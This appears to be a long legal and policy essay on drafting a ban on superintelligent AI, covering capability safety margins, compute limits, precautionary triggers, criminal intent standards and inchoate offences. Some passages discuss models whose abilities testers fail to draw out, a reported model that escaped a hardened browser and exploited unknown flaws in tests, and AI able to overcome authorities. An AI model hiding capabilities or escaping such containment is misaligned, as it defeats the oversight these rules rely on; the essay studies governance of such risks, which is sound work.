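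The law should require officials to compare each model with a fixed point instead of with its predecessor, because small improvements compound. Suppose an official approves any model that is at most 10% better than the last one approved. After 22 approvals, the newest model could be about eight times as good as the original, since $1.1^{22} \approx 8.1$, though no single approval looked unreasonable.

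Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a model "greatly" exceeds humans. More testing won't settle this because the word is vague, so a legislature has to pick a boundary, such as the ability to do tasks that take a specialist 1,000 hours. An examiner may then be uncertain whether a particular model's limit is 600 hours or 1,400. Better tests reduce that uncertainty, and a margin protects against what remains. But a margin doesn't remove vagueness, and a rule that developers must stay "well below" superintelligence adds a second vague boundary to the first.

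### What the margin has to cover

A regulator could build the margin from four parts:

$$M = e \times h \times 2^{t/d} \times j$$

Here $e$ allows for measurement error, $h$ for ability that testers failed to draw out, and $j$ for a jump between one training run and the next. The remaining part allows for growth during a review of length $t$, where $d$ is the time ability takes to double. Developers would have to stop at the prohibited level divided by $M$.

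METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It is a convenient unit, but it is hard to measure for long tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, of which only five have measured human times. An examiner would have even less evidence near 1,000 hours.

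Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. In a hacking test described in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. Researchers at Google later raised that to 100% with better tools and repeated attempts. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that developers who argue a model is incapable of catastrophe need "a large margin of safety", because somebody may later improve the software around it.

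Growth during review probably accounts for the largest part of the margin. If ability doubles every four months and a review takes a year, ability doubles three times before officials decide, so the margin must cover a factor of eight. Ho and colleagues' trend is similar, at 7.6 times a year. METR's estimate since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, so growth over a one-year review would be between about 5-fold and 11-fold.

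Progress could also accelerate. If the doubling time fell to two months, the factor for a one-year review would be 64. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method could detect it within two or three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which progress had not accelerated.

The last part of the margin is how much capability can grow between tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the company's safety policy, reports that in 2024 Anthropic decided to fully reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by any gain in efficiency) or six months of improvements made after training. Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply that a fourfold increase in effective compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.4.

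Suppose measurement error could be a factor of 1.5 and hidden ability a factor of two. These two figures are only guesses. The whole margin is then

$$1.5 \times 2 \times 8 \times 2.4 \approx 58$$

and if the prohibited level is 1,000 hours, developers must stop at about 17. Multiplying the parts assumes that everything goes wrong at once, so a regulator might accept less. The regulator could also shrink the margin by making developers stop improving a model while officials review it. The factor of eight would fall to about one, the margin to about seven, and the stopping point would rise to about 140 hours.

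### A fixed compute limit gets weaker

A limit on training compute needs a margin too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations today would take about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ after four years. The largest unmonitored cluster that the draft international agreement allows would need about 20 years for the larger run and about three months for the smaller one.

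Computing power is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of about 230 in four years.

Threefold a year is a common estimate, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, with a range from one to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from about 1.1 to 300, and its author tentatively guesses ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the models that reached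 each level of ability with the least compute, and gets 16 or 60 depending on how it combines the results.

| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | Compute needed after four years, starting from $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Used by Scher and colleagues | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | $7.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | $10^{21}$ |
| 16 times | MIRI, lower figure | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
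| 60 times | MIRI, higher figure | $7.7 \times 10^{17}$ |

At sixfold a year, the run would be too small to need approval under the draft agreement. At sixtyfold, a single H100 could finish it in about 13 minutes, so there is good reason to doubt that rate could last four years. MIRI's author expects about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

A ban might slow these gains. Distillation, for example, would help less if nobody could build better large models to imitate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that much of the measured gain depends on scale. Epoch AI reports that in its experiments a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that pattern holds, runs that can't grow will gain less. But the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$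 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

Even so, a legislature shouldn't set the limit once and never change it. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, it would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Scher and colleagues point out that steady progress would give governments plenty of warning that their limit was failing, whereas a sudden invention might give very little. The initial limit therefore needs some safety margin in case of such an invention.

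### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI used a precautionary trigger in August 2026. Its safety policy says a model has a "Critical" level of hacking ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its model Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

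OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

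So OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, though one correct suspicion doesn't show how often the same rule would raise a false alarm. The company also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but it attributes that to the Hugging Face attack, so the pause can't be credited entirely to the trigger.

This trigger would have come too late for a ban, because Astra already existed. It also led to safeguards rather than a permanent stop. AI companies normally use such levels this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes them as points at which a developer needs additional safety measures, after which the work may continue. A ban would need a trigger that applies to the next training run before it starts.

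The phrase "cannot rule out" also needs a limit, because testers can never prove that a model lacks an ability. Read literally, it might cover almost any large model. OpenAI's concern was based on specific test results. A law should likewise require listed warning signs, or a stated probability such as 5%, before the trigger applies.

### Kilograms and enrichment levels

Nuclear inspectors have used similar wording for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is the 8 kilograms that Hernandez cited, which allows for material lost in manufacturing. Critics have long argued that this figure is too high, because a skilled designer needs much less.

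The IAEA draws a line for uranium at 20% enrichment, meaning that 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. It defines a significant quantity as 25 kilograms of that isotope above the line and 75 kilograms below it. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but a plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to get there. A drafter who set an AI limit at 20% of some score could overestimate the margin in the same way, and should ask how much work remains.

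The IAEA deals with this by also estimating how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb:

- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal: seven to ten days
- Pure compounds of either: one to three weeks
- Either of them in used reactor fuel: one to three months
- Uranium enriched to less than 20%: three to 12 months

These estimates assume that the country has already built the necessary factories and tested every process. The shorter the time, the sooner inspectors need to detect a theft. An AI regulator could likewise consider how long a model would take to reach the prohibited level. If ability doubles every four months, a model at one-eighth of that level is a year away and a model at half of it is four months away. An annual inspection could just about catch the first in time, but could easily miss the second.

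The IAEA also has a term for the problem of small steps, "protracted diversion," which means removing material in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. Inspectors look for it by checking the total over an accounting period. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's total progress since a fixed date.

The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they know roughly how much a bomb needs because governments have built bombs. A country may also own many significant quantities if it accepts inspection, so a cautious figure restricts it little. A cautious figure in a ban is more restrictive because developers would have to give up any system above it.

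### The cost of a wide margin

Opponents of a wide margin can fairly object that it outlaws valuable systems on speculation. With a margin of 58 and a doubling every four months, the law would forbid everything developers could have built in the two years before they reached the prohibited level. *Safety Cases* predicts that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities, so many of the most useful systems may fall inside the margin. Some patients could die without drugs that those systems would have designed.

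Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up benefits and imposes costs on industry. They reply that the costs of the two possible mistakes are very unequal, since a limit that is too low delays useful technology and one that is too high could end in extinction. If $B$ is the cost of stopping a safe system and $L$ is the cost of allowing a catastrophic one, a government should stop a system when the probability of catastrophe is above

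$$p^* = \frac{B}{B + L}$$

If the catastrophe is 99 times worse, the government should stop at 1%.

This is a good argument for some margin, but it can justify a margin of almost any width. If extinction is a million times worse than losing a useful product, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is enough to justify giving up the product, and somebody could claim that an ordinary chatbot poses that risk. The probability therefore has to come from evidence about the system or the next training run.

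### When to narrow it

The IAEA can inspect certain facilities less intensively in a country that has accepted its fuller inspections if it finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material anywhere in that country. An AI regulator could also narrow the margin one part at a time.

Measurement error would shrink if METR or another group timed skilled people on many more long tasks. The allowance for hidden ability could fall if independent teams, given months and a large budget, repeatedly failed to elicit much better performance from models than the official examiners had.

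For jumps in capability, developers could register a forecast before each training run and compare it with the result. Twenty accurate forecasts in a row would be encouraging, but a developer whose forecasts were badly wrong one time in eight would still have about a 7% chance of such a streak. The regulator should also give less weight to forecasts about small, routine runs, because a dangerous run is likely to use a new method.

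A compute limit could have a smaller margin if researchers agreed on how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli estimates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could start to accelerate itself, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. The companies that train the largest models have the best data on this rate, and a regulator could require them to share that data as a condition of a smaller margin.

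Proof that people could control a superintelligence would be a reason to lift the ban, not to narrow the margin. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments should look for a years-long record of researchers solving AI safety problems. Better measurement of a model's abilities wouldn't provide such a record.

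## How could intent to build superintelligence be judged?

Even with a wide margin, a developer could cross the line without meaning to. Suppose a laboratory trains a larger version of its general model. Its managers say they want "useful assistants", and they have no plan to build anything else. Examiners then find that the finished model meets the legal definition of superintelligence. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on the mental state the law requires.

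American lawyers often rank mental elements by the four levels in the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Legislatures sometimes go below all four and impose strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind.

| Mental element | What a prosecutor must prove | Are the managers guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | They wanted to build a superintelligence | No, if they really only wanted assistants |
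| Knowledge | They were practically certain that the run would produce one | Almost certainly not, because nobody can forecast a model's abilities that well |
| Recklessness | They were aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway | It depends on what their forecasts and colleagues had told them |
| Negligence | They should have been aware of such a risk, even if they weren't | Yes, if any competent developer would have seen it coming |
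| Strict liability | The model meets the definition | Yes |

A ban that required purpose would miss a company that expected to build a superintelligence but didn't care whether it did. Requiring knowledge can keep a vague statute from being struck down, as in *McFadden*, but developers rarely know before a training run that it will produce a superintelligence. Strict liability would imprison people for a result they didn't foresee. That leaves recklessness and negligence as the realistic standards in most cases.

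If two laboratories had identical training runs, a recklessness test would catch the one that thought superintelligence was a year away but not the one that sincerely thought it was decades away. British courts also judge recklessness by what the defendant realised. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage, because they hadn't realised that the fire might spread. This rule is humane for children, but it would reward an AI company for not thinking about the danger.

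It is also unclear how large a risk must be to count as "substantial," because that depends on the reason for taking it. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but a driver may not take a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian to save a minute. If the laboratory forecast a 2% chance that its system would cross the legal threshold for superintelligence, a jury would have to weigh that risk against the value of a better assistant.

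### Recklessness in the American bill

Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the American bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" could get up to 20 years in prison. The Standard adds that the prison terms apply to reckless breaches of certain provisions, and that other people could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry.

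A chief executive who approved a reckless training run could therefore face prison, and so could somebody who trained a model outside any company. An engineer who only followed the executive's instructions probably would not, unless a court counted her as a decision-maker.

According to Tom's Guide, the bill forbids developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence. Reason reports that it also forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any one of six precursor traits. An investor could therefore break the law by funding a model they never saw.

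A recklessness standard protects developers far less from the precursor rules than from the ban on superintelligence itself, because developers can already measure the first trait on the precursor list, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release said models could already automate research, and cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. An executive who had read that estimate could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

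The sponsors' release, in the Orlando Advocate, mentions no state of mind. The sponsors promise penalties for "any person or entity that attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, so a reader might think an honest mistake could lead to 20 years in prison. They also promise companies the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Congress should specify what a company must have known before a court can dissolve it.

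### Assuming the aim

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids the problem of proving intent. Development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who found a secret run of $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would only have to show its size and that nobody had authorised it. The clause doesn't mention any way for the developer to prove a different aim, such as building a model to translate novels.

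This is reasonable between governments, which mainly want the run to stop. A wrong assumption could still do harm, because the version by Scher and colleagues would let the coalition of member states disrupt a suspected superintelligence project. A government would want the chance to explain an honest mistake before anyone sabotaged its data centre.

Criminal courts are much stricter. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that instruction unconstitutional, because the jurors might have thought they had to find intent, or that the defendant had to disprove it. The prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

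American courts let a legislature invite jurors to infer one fact from another if the inference is more likely than not to be right. In 1969 the psychologist Timothy Leary challenged a law that presumed anyone caught with marijuana knew it had been smuggled into the country. He won because many users would not have known where it came from.

The treaty's presumption might fail the same test. By mid-2025, developers had trained dozens of models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and many of those developers were presumably trying to make a better chatbot. A company that hid a training run that large after a ban would look more suspicious, but it might only have wanted to get ahead of its competitors.

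European courts are somewhat more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man had collected a locked trunk from a Paris airport, and customs officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis in it. French law presumed he was responsible for smuggling it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this presumption because the French courts had still weighed the evidence, and he could have escaped liability by proving, for example, that he couldn't possibly have known about the drugs. A British version of the treaty's presumption would be safer if the developer could rebut it.

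A legislature doesn't need the presumption if it leaves the aim out of the offence. It could criminalise starting a run while knowing that the run is above the limit and has no licence. The laboratory in the example would know both facts, since it pays for the computers and would be the one applying for the licence. Prosecutors could then seek a longer sentence by proving that the defendant wanted to build superintelligence.

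### Evidence that survives a change of name

Where the aim matters, a prosecutor would probably start with the company's public statements. S.S. Rana & Co.'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Flags Ethical And Security Concerns Around AI Systems* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Meta announced that "personal superintelligence" was in sight, with a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs to develop it. Meta could answer that it used the term to market a helpful personal assistant, and that nobody there meant a machine able to overthrow governments.

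A statement can also show awareness without showing purpose. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His post is good evidence that he knew of the danger, but he also urged the industry to change course, so it is poor evidence that he wanted to create that danger.

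A ban that relied on declared aims would mostly punish companies for being candid, because any company can stop using the word "superintelligence". For example, a company could rename its superintelligence laboratory the Assistant Group and delete the old mission statement, while the same 500 researchers kept using the same data centre to build a model that could replace them.

The records that researchers need to do the work are harder to hide. The most useful are probably the training targets, which specify what the developer rewards the model for doing. If the Assistant Group spent 2% of its reinforcement learning on booking holidays and 60% on designing neural networks, a jury could reasonably doubt that it mainly wanted to help people book holidays. Internal plans can show what managers expected the model to do, and job advertisements can show which abilities the developer was working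 on. A purchase of 100,000 chips shows much less, because a company might need them all to serve existing customers.

International inspectors would need to combine several kinds of evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest tracking chips through the supply chain, monitoring electricity use, carrying out short-notice inspections, interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers. Tracking chips and electricity can reveal a large computation, but inspectors would usually need documents or witnesses to learn its purpose.

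Ignored warnings are the best evidence of recklessness. Miotti cites a warning from Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic, that those working on superintelligence think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. A court would want to know who believed this and whether they were thinking of the training run in question. A forecast for that run that a manager had read and overruled would be far stronger evidence.

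Companies have also promised to stop if their technology becomes too hard to operate safely, and MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited such promises in support of the bill. A company that made such a promise and then continued despite its own warning signs would struggle to claim it hadn't considered the risk. But its lawyers will advise it to promise nothing next time, and perhaps to write nothing down.

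A company could also close the team that produces the warnings. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached dangerous levels, soon after saying it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in one of its models. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may give the same work to other employees. American courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge only if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A law could more simply require a written forecast before every large run and penalise a company that didn't make one.

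### Purposes, types and quantities

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons consider both purpose and physical evidence of purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

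The criterion allows for substances that can be both medicines and weapons. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but a vial of Botox contains only a few billionths of a gram of it. A clinic could easily justify having a box of vials, but a kilogram of pure toxin would be hard to justify. The criterion also covers poisons invented after the treaties were written, which a list of specific poisons could not.

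The quantity of a material Iraq imported helped to expose its biological weapons programme. In 1995 United Nations inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said the material was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents.

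The criterion works less well for general AI. Someone who tries to build a superintelligence may sincerely want to cure cancer, which is a peaceful purpose. The weapons conventions are mainly about people who intend harm, whereas most supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that well-meaning people will lose control.

The amount of compute also reveals less about intent than the amount of growth medium does. Hospitals need a limited amount of growth medium, but customers would almost always like a more capable assistant, so a company could give the same innocent reason for a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP and for one of $10^{28}$. The type of model wouldn't help much either, because a model that plans holidays might also be able to plan cyberattacks.

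The idea could still work in licensing if officials rejected "useful assistants" as too vague a purpose. A developer would have to name a specific use and show that the size of the training run and the training tasks fitted it. If a company wanted to translate hospital letters, an official could ask why it needed $10^{27}$ FLOP and why it was training the model to break into computers. A company that wanted to sell a general assistant couldn't pass this test, so officials would have to judge its application by the model's abilities instead.

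### What a company knows

In a large company, the relevant facts may be spread among people who each know only one of them. Suppose one engineer sees that the current model has begun to improve its own training code, another knows that the next run will use ten times as much compute, and a manager knows that the safety team has lost half its staff. Each fact might seem tolerable alone, and nobody puts them together.

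An American court once let prosecutors prove what a company knew by adding together what its employees knew. A customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank didn't report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and an appeal court upheld the bank's conviction in 1987. Later courts have been wary of using this method to prove a guilty intention that no single employee had.

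British courts have been less willing to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry blamed failures throughout the company, but the company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty and the judge wouldn't combine the faults of several. In 2007 Parliament created an offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends partly on how badly senior managers organised the company's activities.

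A superintelligence ban could instead require one person to collect what the company's employees know. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and they can go to prison for certifying accounts they know are false. An AI company's chief executive could have to certify, before each large training run, that she had asked every relevant team for its forecasts and concerns and had passed them on to the regulator. She could then no longer say that the engineer's discovery never reached her, unless the engineer had concealed it.

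This wouldn't help much when the knowledge is split between companies, as in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that Mondaq describes. For joint work, both companies should have to sign the same description of what the system can do and access.

### When nobody intended it

Suppose the laboratory made honest forecasts and had a valid licence, and nobody was reckless or even negligent, but the model turned out far more capable than anyone had predicted.

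Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* describes a similar gap in American hacking law. The law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission, and a company whose AI does so can say it didn't expect that. California has closed part of the gap in civil cases, where a defendant can't argue that the AI acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the rule isn't strict liability.

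A court should be able to order the destruction of a superintelligent model without proof of fault, because an accidental superintelligence would be as dangerous as a deliberate one. The company would lose its investment, which would give it a strong reason to be careful. But a court should need proof of at least recklessness to imprison anyone.

Once the laboratory saw the test results, it would knowingly possess a prohibited system, and the American bill reportedly forbids possessing even precursors. Without a grace period, a manager who discovered the accident would have a reason to hide it. The law should therefore give the laboratory a short time, perhaps 24 hours, to stop the model, secure the weights and tell the regulator. If it did so, nobody should face prosecution for possessing the model during that time.

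A company might abuse this protection by gambling on a dangerous run and reporting the result if it went wrong. The protection should therefore cover only possession of the model, so that prosecutors could still charge managers for recklessly starting the run. If the company kept using the model after the 24 hours, prosecutors wouldn't need to argue about its original aim, because the test results would show that it knew what the model could do.

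## When does preparing to build it become an offence?

If a company has set out to build a superintelligence but hasn't finished, its intention may be clear even though there is no prohibited system for a court to examine. Prosecutors deal with such cases through inchoate offences, which are crimes people can commit before any harm happens. The main ones are attempt, conspiracy and, in some countries, preparation.

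For most crimes, laws against preparation only supplement the law against the crime itself. Police usually catch burglars after a burglary, and the fear of prison deters some people from trying. If supporters of a ban are right about superintelligence, later arrests and the fear of prison wouldn't help much. There might be no working court after it was built, and a developer who expected to control it wouldn't expect to stand trial.

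English lawmakers faced a similar difficulty with treason, because a successful coup leaves nobody to prosecute the plotters. The Treason Act 1351 therefore made it a crime to "compass or imagine" the king's death. Prosecutors had to prove some act that revealed the plan, but they didn't have to wait for anyone to attack the king.

### How early each offence begins

Under section 5.01 of the American Law Institute's influential *Model Penal Code* (1985), an annotated edition of the 1962 code, a person is guilty of attempt if he purposely takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must also strongly corroborate his criminal purpose. A textbook chapter, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, explains that guilt under older attempt law depended on how much the defendant still had to do, whereas under the code it depends on what he has already done. The code's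 drafters thought that somebody who takes such a step is dangerous enough to arrest, even if he is far from finishing.

Federal courts use a similar test, but there is no general federal offence of attempt, so Congress has to add attempt to each criminal statute separately.

The Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which applies in England and Wales, requires an attempt to involve an act that is "more than merely preparatory". This test can be hard to meet. A teacher found a stranger in the boys' lavatory of a school, and the man left behind a bag containing a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about his intentions, but in 1996 it quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil.

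Conspiracy can begin much earlier. Section 5.03 of the Model Penal Code covers people who agree to commit a crime and want it to happen. For the most serious crimes the agreement is enough, and for others one of them must also do something to carry it out. English law requires only the agreement.

Parliament passed section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 after the London bombings of July 2005. It applies to anyone who intends to commit terrorism, or to help someone else commit it, and who engages in "any conduct" to prepare for it. A person acting alone can commit the offence, and the maximum sentence is life in prison.

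Critics of section 5 object that a person can commit the offence by doing something otherwise innocent, such as buying a rucksack or booking a flight, so the verdict depends almost entirely on what the jury thinks he was planning. He may also have months left to change his mind. The usual argument for the offence is that police can't safely wait until the last minute to stop a bomb plot, and this is also the best argument for a similar offence in a superintelligence ban.

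### One project from memo to machine

Suppose a law makes it a serious crime to develop a superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds humans in most domains. A company then does the following:

- In January the chief executive writes a memo proposing "a mind that beats people at nearly everything", and two directors agree to build it.
- In March the company hires 40 researchers.
- In June it orders 100,000 H100 chips.
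- In October the researchers test a new training method on small models, using about $10^{22}$ FLOP each time.
- In February the main training run starts. It will take $10^{27}$ FLOP, or about four months.
- In July the company begins large-scale reinforcement learning, which it expects to take the model past human level.

The table shows when each offence would probably apply, assuming prosecutors have the memo. The last column covers a hypothetical AI offence copied from section 5 of the Terrorism Act.

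| Step | Conspiracy | Attempt under the Model Penal Code | Attempt in England | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo and agreement | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Hiring | Yes | Probably not, because the researchers could do other work | No | Yes |
| Chip order | Yes | Perhaps, if the company has no other use for so many chips | No | Yes |
| Small experiments | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
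| Main training run | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is uncertain whether the main training run would count as an attempt in England, because judges ask whether the defendant has begun the crime itself. The company would argue that in February it was still making the material it would use in July.

Some of these dates could change depending on what "develop" means, so a drafter should specify the meaning. If it covers the whole development process, the completed crime might begin with the experiments in October, and the chip order might then be an attempt. If it means finishing a superintelligence, the completed crime might not happen until the autumn.

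Prosecutors would have a much weaker case without the memo. If the managers only wanted useful assistants, none of these four offences would normally apply, even in July, because recklessness about the result isn't enough. Section 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, contains one exception. Someone who believes that his act will cause the forbidden result "without further conduct on his part" can be guilty even if he doesn't want that result. An executive who starts a fully automated run, convinced that it will produce a superintelligence, could therefore be guilty of attempt, but one who expects to make more decisions along the way could not be guilty on that basis.

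Intent would be even harder to prove under the British bill, because a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company intended its system to be able to overcome the police, the armed forces or other authorities. The memo shows that the chief executive wanted a machine cleverer than people, but she may never have considered whether it could overcome the authorities. A harm-based definition therefore works badly with the ordinary law of attempt, because hardly anyone sets out to build a machine that could defeat the state. The bill partly avoids this problem with its separate offences about precursor skills.

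A licensing rule doesn't depend on the memo at all. On 100,000 chips, each doing $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at half efficiency, the main run would pass the American bill's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations after

$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{10^5 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} = 10^5 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 28 hours. Roll Call reports that the new department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development. A prosecutor could then charge the company with starting without an approved plan, if the rules made that a crime.

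### A method that could never have worked

Even if the company's new training method were useless, that would not be a defence to attempt in either country. Under Section 5.01, liability depends on the facts as the defendant believes them to be. In 1986 the House of Lords likewise upheld the conviction of Pyare Shivpuri, who thought he was handling illegal drugs when the powder in his suitcase was harmless vegetable matter.

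This rule would help prosecutors, who could never prove that an unfinished run would have succeeded. They would need to prove only what the company was trying to do. But a court could then imprison people for sincerely pursuing a hopeless method, and could not punish a careless company with a working method until its model was finished.

Under the Model Penal Code, a judge can reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant endangers the public. This rule should protect someone who tries to build superintelligence by training a chatbot on a gaming laptop, but not someone who tries an unusual method on 100,000 chips, because researchers disagree too much about which methods could work.

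A defendant must still intend to build something that fits the legal definition. If a company calls its planned shopping assistant "superintelligence" and wrongly believes the law bans it, the company isn't attempting a crime.

### Giving up halfway

Suppose the chief executive reads an alarming safety report in March and stops the main run. Under the Model Penal Code, she has a defence to a charge of attempt if she gave up the plan completely and voluntarily. Her decision wasn't voluntary if she stopped because inspectors were coming, or complete if she meant to start again after they left.

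Open Casebook's *Inchoate Offenses* tests students on the difference between postponing a crime and renouncing it, using a story about two would-be bank robbers. On the first day they find the bank too crowded and postpone the robbery. On the second they sit outside, decide to change their ways, and are about to leave when the FBI arrests them. Only the second decision could be a real renunciation. A company that stops training because electricity is too expensive this month has merely postponed it, as the robbers did on the first day.

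The code is stricter about conspiracy, because a member who backs out must also stop the plan from succeeding. A researcher who resigned in protest would have no defence if her colleagues carried on, but she might have one if she told the regulator in time for it to stop the training run. English law does not treat backing out as a defence to a charge of attempt, though a judge can pass a lighter sentence.

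For a superintelligence ban the American approach is better, because the public gains most if a developer stops at the last moment, and a developer who knows she is already guilty has less reason to stop. But an abandoned training run is more dangerous than an abandoned robbery, because it leaves a half-trained model that somebody else could finish. The defence should therefore require the developer to report the run and to hand over or delete every saved copy of the model.

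### Suppliers, investors and junior engineers

Each of these steps requires help from other people. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who knowingly helps with a crime is normally an accomplice only if she also wants the crime to happen.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to merchants in two cases. In 1940 it refused to treat people as conspirators merely for selling sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Three years later it upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the company had encouraged him to buy more by offering bulk discounts.

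A chipmaker that fills an order for 100,000 chips is more like the sugar merchant, since many customers place large orders for lawful reasons. A cloud provider would be more like the drug company if it had read the memo and then offered a discount to win the contract. If a law made chips a restricted product, sellers would have to ask more questions, and their ignorance would look more suspicious.

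The American bill treats investors more harshly. It forbids funding a system with a precursor trait, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that an investor joined a conspiracy. Without a further limit, a pension fund that owned shares in a large technology company could be at risk of prosecution. Congress should confine the offence to people who know about a particular project and choose to fund it.

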